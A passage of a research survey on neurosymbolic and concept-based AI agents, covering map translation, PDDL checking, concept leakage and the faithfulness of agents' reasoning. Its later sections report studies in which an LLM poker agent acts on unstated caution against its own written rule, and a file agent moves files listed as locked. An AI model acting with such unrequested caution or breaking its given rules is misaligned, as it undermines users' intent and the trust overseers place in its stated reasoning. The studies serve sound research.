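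The language model receives a text map, a list of which regions border each other, and an instruction such as to go east past the wall, north, and then west. It must answer with a sequence of regions, such as 5 → 11 → 2 → 3 → 4. The answer's score, G-BLEU, measures how many regions and short runs of regions it shares with a reference route, and 1 is a perfect match. The score is strict. If the example above were the reference route, the answer 5 → 11 → 12 → 2 → 3 → 4 would score only 0.5 by the usual formula, although the extra region might be a harmless detour. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether the robot would have reached its goal.

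These are average scores in Ant Maze over four runs with one instruction:

| Model | Coarsest map | Second | Third | Finest map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Grok | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Finer symbols made translation harder for every model, though not at every step. In Ant Fall, all four models did worse on the second map than on the first, but improved on the finest. Ma and colleagues think the second map was confusing because one large region bordered many small ones, so "go right" could lead to any of several regions.

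For the main experiment, they wrote 11 versions of each instruction and gave each version to o3-mini ten times per map, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The average score in Ant Maze again declined slightly as the maps got finer. Scores varied more when 11 other people wrote the instructions in their own words. Some of these instructions referred to the regions, as in "Move right across three regions", but this didn't reliably help. Instructions written for the finest map didn't score especially well on it either.

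Scores were lowest for the part of Ant Fall after the robot has pushed the block. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model fails to account for the change to the environment, but outdated symbols in the prompt may explain part of the failure. For the finest map, the list of borders has no connection between the robot's side of the pit and the goal's side, because the pit was still open when the list was made. The prompt includes a note that the block can bridge the pit, but it ends with an instruction to check that the robot can move directly from each region to the next, and to correct the route if it can't. A model that checked the route against the list would reject the right answer. Updating the list after the push would be an easy way to test this explanation.

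### A coordinator and agents that keep to their rules

Errors can also arise when a language model directs symbolic agents. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, a workshop paper, had an LLM coordinate three agents on a logic puzzle. Four people live in four houses, each with a colour, a pet and a drink. All three agents know a few facts, such as that Bob lives in the second house, but each has its own set of rules:

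- Agent A knows which things go together (Alice lives in the red house).
- Agent B knows about positions (Bob lives next to the dog).
- Agent C knows what is ruled out (David doesn't live in the first house).

In each round, the coordinator picked an agent and a question, and a shared record tracked the remaining possibilities. The coordinator stayed the same while the agents varied between LLMs with rules in ordinary language, LLMs with rules in the style of the logic language Prolog, and actual Prolog programs.

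| Agents | Puzzle solved | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Actions within the agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, ordinary language | Yes | 48 | 13 | 89% |
| LLMs, Prolog style | Yes | 40 | 14 | 81% |
| Prolog programs | No | 31 | 5 | 100% |

The Prolog agents made no mistakes, but the coordinator kept asking them similar questions that produced nothing new. The puzzle doesn't require many questions. Provided that the record also applies the rule that no two houses share a value, six are enough:

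1. C rules out David in the first house, so Alice lives there.
2. A makes her house red.
3. B makes the third house green, which leaves yellow for the fourth.
4. A puts the milk in the first house.
5. B puts the dog in the third.
6. C rules out the fish in the yellow house.

The coordinator had 31 rounds and didn't find such an order, so the fault is probably in its choice of questions.

The LLM agents partly made up for this by ruling out possibilities that their own rules didn't exclude, which they did 4 times with ordinary language and 12 times with Prolog-style rules. Some of these eliminations may have been harmless, since the measure also penalises an agent for crossing out a possibility that is already gone. But a team that solves one puzzle through unjustified guesses could fail badly on another where the guesses are wrong, and a score for solving the puzzle wouldn't show whether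 the team had guessed.

The experiment covers only one small puzzle, with individual runs chosen as representative. The paper's introduction mentions that the mixed team solved the puzzle after the researchers added plan reviews and checks on the coordinator's steps, but the results don't include figures for that version. Still, the experiment is a useful warning about putting reliable symbolic parts under a prompt-driven coordinator, because the team failed even though its Prolog agents were perfectly stable.

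### Translate once, then check

Supporters of symbolic designs can reasonably reply that a symbolic agent can translate a task once and check the translation before using it, whereas wording can affect a prompt-driven agent at every step.

Let q be the chance that a translation is wrong and c the share of wrong translations that a check catches. Assume that the agent can repair any mistake the check catches. For the prompt-driven agent, the earlier formula for compounding errors applies, with a chance e of a fatal error at each of n steps. Then

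symbolic failure rate = q × (1 − c)

prompt-driven failure rate = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With q = 10% and c = 80%, the symbolic agent fails 2% of the time. With e = 1% and 30 steps, the prompt-driven agent fails 26% of the time, although it has a much lower error rate per decision.

The reply therefore depends heavily on c. Running a solver is the simplest check, and according to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), it reliably exposes missing objects, misused predicates and incomplete starting facts that make a task invalid or unsolvable. But both *PDDLCoder* (2026) and *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) acknowledge that a file can be valid and solvable and still describe the wrong task.

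Huang and Zhang's results show how large this gap can be, because they recorded both how often the solver returned a plan and how often the plan was correct. All the tasks had solutions, so a missing plan is a sign that the translation is wrong. These are the failures out of 100 tasks with natural descriptions:

| Model and domain | Failures | No plan (caught) | Wrong plan (missed) | Share caught |
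|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BlocksWorld | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| o3-mini, BlocksWorld | 32 | 21 | 11 | 66% |
| o3-mini, Logistics | 93 | 57 | 36 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Logistics | 91 | 49 | 42 | 54% |

With the rigid descriptions, the solver caught every failure in three of these four cases and 85% in the other (o3-mini in Logistics). So natural wording makes translation errors both more common and harder to catch.

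A better check is to test what a program does as well as whether it runs, as ABCAgent's variants do. In the long loops, 64% of records were correct with these variants and none were correct without them. A person can also check a short program or plan by reading it. Neither check settles what an ambiguous request means. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, translated video-game testers' informal goals and traced occasional failures to ambiguous language and to things that the game's symbols couldn't represent. For ambiguity, *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* suggests explaining the finished file back to the user, which seems sensible when a mistake would be serious.

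### When the agent has to keep translating

The reply works best for a task that recurs under stable conditions, such as a customer-service procedure that a company uses thousands of times. The effort of careful checking is then spread over many uses, and the checking is also necessary, because an uncaught error will affect every customer to whom it applies. The reply works less well for a one-off task, where all that effort goes into a single use.

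It works worst when the agent has to translate again and again. With r translations, the symbolic failure rate becomes

1 − (1 − q × (1 − c))ʳ

In the example above, 15 translations raise the chance of at least one error from 2% to 26%, the same as for the prompt-driven agent. Real errors are less independent than this calculation assumes, but each new translation can still introduce a mistake.

In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents in this position. In one of their two environments, an agent looks for a coin in a set of rooms without knowing how the rooms connect. In the symbolic design, the model writes new PDDL files in each round, a solver plans from them, and the agent follows the plan until it finishes or a move fails.

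Some of the resulting errors were unrelated to the user's wording. The model sometimes failed to update the agent's location, so the solver planned from a room that the agent had already left. Such a plan may still be valid for the file, in which case the solver reports no error. The missed updates lowered the success of the cautious version of the symbolic agent, which planned only from what it had observed.

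A bolder version planned all the way to the goal by filling in unknown connections. The researchers gave it statistics, such as that one room is west of another 83% of the time. Standard PDDL cannot express probabilities, so the model wrote many of these guesses, especially the likelier ones, into the file as facts. When the statistics were available, bold agents needed about 40% fewer model calls than cautious ones, but more of their moves failed. The statistics in this experiment were accurate. Huang and colleagues expect that writing guesses as facts would be harmful if the statistics were wrong, but they did not test this.

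Frequent replanning therefore removes much of the advantage of translating once, but an agent doesn't have to translate everything again. The rules of the world usually stay the same between rounds, and only some of the facts change. Ordinary code can update many of those facts, such as the agent's location after a successful move, much as the tracker of Xie and colleagues does. The model would then have to translate only new information that arrives in words.

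## Do named concepts explain what a system does?

Nourzad and colleagues also claim that a shared vocabulary makes an agent's plans easier to interpret. This could mean that a person can read the plan, that its names mean what the reader thinks they mean, or that the named concepts cause the agent's behaviour. A plan can be readable without the other two being true.

An action such as Push(block 2, 3 steps) does well on all three. A person can read it, ordinary code defines "push", and the same code produces the moves. The names are less reliable when a neural network decides whether a concept applies, as with most learned concepts. A label such as "curved beak" then means whatever the network learned to detect, which may not be a curved beak.

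### Allergies in a picture of a blood cell

*Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies images using written rules. The paper calls it a multi-agent system because several models work in sequence, but it doesn't act in an environment. It is still useful here because it addresses the problem of concept names that don't fit the data.

In an earlier method, Symbol-LLM, a language model receives only the name of a class and writes symbols (short descriptions) and rules for it. One rule for "basophil", a type of white blood cell, combined "presence of cells associated with allergic reactions" with "presence of an allergic stimulus". Basophils play a part in allergies, but a picture of a blood cell doesn't show an allergic stimulus. The model had never received the pictures, so its symbols came from associations with the word. Sinha and colleagues call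 such symbols hallucinated. For farmland in satellite images, the rules mentioned grazing livestock and tractors, which are common on farms but little help in recognising land use from above.

Concept-RuleNet uses training images from the start:

1. A vision-language model lists visible features in a sample of images from each class, such as a grid-like pattern of buildings.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the class name and these features, and proposes symbols.
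3. It joins up to three symbols with "and" to make a rule, rates how plausible the rule is given the features, and keeps rules that score above 0.7.

To classify a new image, another vision-language model, the verifier, gets a yes-or-no question about each symbol. If a and b are its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no", the symbol's score is

P(yes) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a = 2 and b = −1, this is 0.95. A rule scores as low as its weakest symbol, and a class scores as high as its best rule. The system then combines this with the prediction of an ordinary image model:

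final score = (1 − λ) × ordinary prediction + λ × rule score

In the paper's example, the ordinary model gives 0.48 to basophil, the correct answer, and 0.52 to eosinophil, another blood cell. The best basophil rule scores 0.95, so with λ = 0.5 basophil gets a combined score of 0.715. If the best eosinophil rule scored 0.60, eosinophil's combined score would be 0.56, and the rules would have corrected the mistake.

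The next table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three vision-language models.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | With Symbol-LLM | With Concept-RuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 11.1 | 11.1 | 17.3 |
| DermaMNIST (skin conditions) | 17.1 | 24.5 | 35.0 |
| UC Merced (satellite images) | 48.4 | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| WHU (satellite images) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.7 |
| iNaturalist (species) | 57.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 |

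The gain over Symbol-LLM averages about 5 points but ranges from 0 to 17.6, depending on the model and dataset. On blood cells, even the improved system was wrong more than 80% of the time, so a plausible rule beside its answer could give a reader false confidence.

Sinha and colleagues also report up to 50% fewer hallucinated symbols. They measured this by having a vision-language model estimate how likely each symbol was to be present in the images. On both satellite datasets, the average for Symbol-LLM's symbols was below 0.5. This is good evidence that using images helps, but weaker evidence that the names mean what a person would expect. If vision-language models make the same mistake about "basophilic granules", both the classifier and the check will be wrong in the same way.

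The choice of verifier also changes what a symbol means in practice. Replacing the general-purpose verifier with a medical one raised accuracy on skin conditions from 48.7% to 66.3% for one model, but lowered accuracy in the other five comparisons on medical images. A reader could not predict these changes from the written rules alone.

The rules influence the answer because the formula includes their score, but the ordinary model can outweigh them if it is confident enough. When that happens, the rule shown to the user doesn't explain the answer. Relying almost entirely on the rules isn't a good solution, because it can reduce accuracy. On UC Merced, raising λ, the weight given to the rules, from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 48.0%.

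### Extra information in a concept's score

A concept bottleneck model is meant to prevent this. One network predicts scores for named concepts, and a second predicts the answer from those scores alone. The scores therefore determine the answer, but they may also contain information that the concept names don't describe. Researchers call this concept leakage.

Suppose a bird classifier scores "curved beak" at 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. A person reads both as "yes", but the network that predicts species from these scores can use the difference to tell the two apart. The score then encodes the species, although its label refers only to the beak.

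Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's version of it, and Y the answer. There is leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

The true value is "yes" for both species, so it gives no information about which one is in the picture. If the two species are equally common, the score gives one bit of information, which is enough to identify the species.

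Early work had found leakage in models whose two networks trained together, where the second network's errors could push the first to encode extra useful information in its concept scores. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage also happens when the first network trains alone. They used pictures of handwritten digits with only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". A second network then predicted from the two concept scores whether each digit was odd or even. Without leakage, it should have done no better than guessing, at 50%, but it was right 69% of the time.

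The leak occurs because a score reflects how close a picture is to the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the score also contains information about which digit the picture shows. Rounding scores to yes or no removes this detail, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of rounded concepts can together still carry more information than expected, even if the concepts are random and meaningless.

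### Wing concepts read from the head

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage on the standard test for these models, 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A classifier given people's concept labels for each photograph identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models score above 70%. The human labels are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but the gap suggests that much of the models' accuracy comes from something other than the named concepts.

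When Saralajew and colleagues restricted the network to small patches of the image, the accuracy obtainable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, so much of the extra information had come from outside the patch each score was based on. The restriction also let them trace each score to a place in the image. Scores for head concepts came from near the right place 80% of the time, and scores for body concepts 18% of the time. The network often used the head to judge the body, wings and tail.

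The training labels encourage this shortcut. Every photograph of a species gets the same concept labels, even if the bird's tail is out of view, so a model can easily match the tail label by recognising the species from its head. With separate labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

A concept's score can also fail to reflect what drives the answer. One popular design, the concept embedding model, stores a list of numbers for each concept but shows people a single score. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

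Low leakage doesn't guarantee that a system uses its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by leakage, which is how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts contain than their true values do. One design scored close to zero only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

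Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, because a list of concepts rarely covers everything a task requires. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of species, while a model with 500 extra unnamed numbers identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well. People could still improve its answers by correcting concepts, provided training had also penalised wrong answers when all the concepts were set to their true values. The trade is reasonable if accuracy matters most, but the named concepts then explain only part of each answer.

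People are also unlikely to correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, corrected 50 bird concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. After training with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, 91.2% of the orders included a point where predictions were worse on average than with no corrections. One reason is that the second network has adapted to the first network's usual mistakes, and correcting only some of them produces a combination it didn't receive in training.

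Verghese and colleagues therefore added another penalty:

penalty = max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

It is zero when a correction helps or makes no difference. It reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, while accuracy hardly changed (78.2% before, 78.1% after). That share is still large, but the harm was usually tiny. The average worst increase in the error measure fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Other researchers try to reduce the leakage itself. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a training penalty that lowered two measures of leakage on three image datasets.

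### Robots playing tag

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) also used concepts to train a team of robots to defend a goal against attackers. A robot can tag an opponent that is close by and in front of it, which removes the opponent from the game. The policy, which is a trained network and not an LLM, first predicts five kinds of concept: whether an opponent is in range, which opponent to target, the attackers' strategy, and each opponent's direction and distance.

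In one version, the robots act on these concepts alone. Another has only the first three kinds of concept, plus a channel of unnamed numbers. These are the win rates in percent for teams of two:

| Policy | Simulation | Real robots | Real robots, concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 83 | 25 | 95 |
| Some concepts and unnamed numbers | 51 | 10 | 0 |
| No concepts | 19 | 35 | not possible |

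In simulation, using concepts did not reduce performance, and the concepts-only policy won far more often than the policy without concepts in teams of three and five. But this comparison favors the concept policies, because only they trained with the concepts' true values. The policy without concepts had also learned poorly. On the real robots, it drove in circles and tagged constantly, but still won slightly more games than the uncorrected concept policies. That small difference could be due to chance, since each policy played only 20 games.

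The rise from 25% to 95% is too large to be luck. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, so the network estimated directions and distances incorrectly. Correcting those concepts fixed most of the problem. The version with unnamed numbers had no direction or distance concepts to correct.

However, a program made these corrections, not a person. It supplied the true values at every time step, which a human supervisor could hardly do during a game. Zabounidis and colleagues also did not test whether people could predict the robots' behaviour, but they did test whether the concepts caused it, by forcing them to particular values in simulation. Setting "in range" to yes made the robots tag much more often, and setting the strategy to "left" or "right" sent the defenders to that side. A person who knew the concepts would probably have guessed both effects, so this is good evidence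 that these names are accurate and that the concepts affect behaviour.

Newer systems often learn their concepts without names. In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents for the video game StarCraft that matched or beat strong baselines. The researchers worked out afterwards what each concept referred to by checking which parts of an agent's observation it helped to reconstruct. In one run, "Concept 9" corresponded to a particular enemy unit, and it became much more active as the team began a counter-attack. That fits the interpretation, but the researchers observed the concept without changing it, so the example doesn't show that the concept caused the counter-attack.

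How often a system uses a concept is also a poor guide to its importance. *Prism* (2026) reports on an agent that plays the board game Go using learned concepts. Its most common concept was active in 33% of positions, and replacing that concept's moves with random ones lowered the agent's win rate by 9.4 points. Doing the same for a concept active in 15% of positions lowered it by 48.2 points.

Nearly all of this work lacks human studies. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, notes that researchers rarely use them to test whether concept bottlenecks are interpretable.

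### Reading an agent's reasoning instead

A prompt-driven agent can also be readable, because an LLM can write out its reasoning before it acts. The same questions apply to that text. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, investigated these questions in poker, where a program can check a decision against the numbers it is based on.

The agents had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, a rule, and a decision. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even point at 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its chance of winning was more than 5 points above the break-even point. But it decided to call, because of the hand's "marginal strength".

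Haiku failed to carry out its stated decision in only 0.7% of cases. A cruder program that searched the free text for a decision had given a figure of 26%, mostly because it picked up options the model had only considered. The problem arose earlier, when Haiku went from its rule to a decision. Of the 653 wrong decisions that Wang could analyse, a third broke the agent's own stated rule despite reasonable estimates, and all but one of those were too cautious. So the rule was readable, but the agent often acted on a general caution that wasn't part of it. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They were much rarer for DeepSeek-Reasoner, so the problem depends on the model.

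Written reasoning can still strongly affect what an agent does. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested this with an agent that has to move unlocked files to an archive and leave locked ones alone. They made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With its own reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as many as the 45 in which it moved the file when it really was unlocked. Editing only the statements about the lock changed the agent's action in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the conclusion and plan in the text more than the individual facts.

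Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced the reasoning with a table, similar to a symbolic record, that accurately listed every file's location and lock. On a separate set of saved decisions, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule with neither reasoning nor a table. The table reduced this to 32%, and the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. The model often moved files that the table listed as locked.
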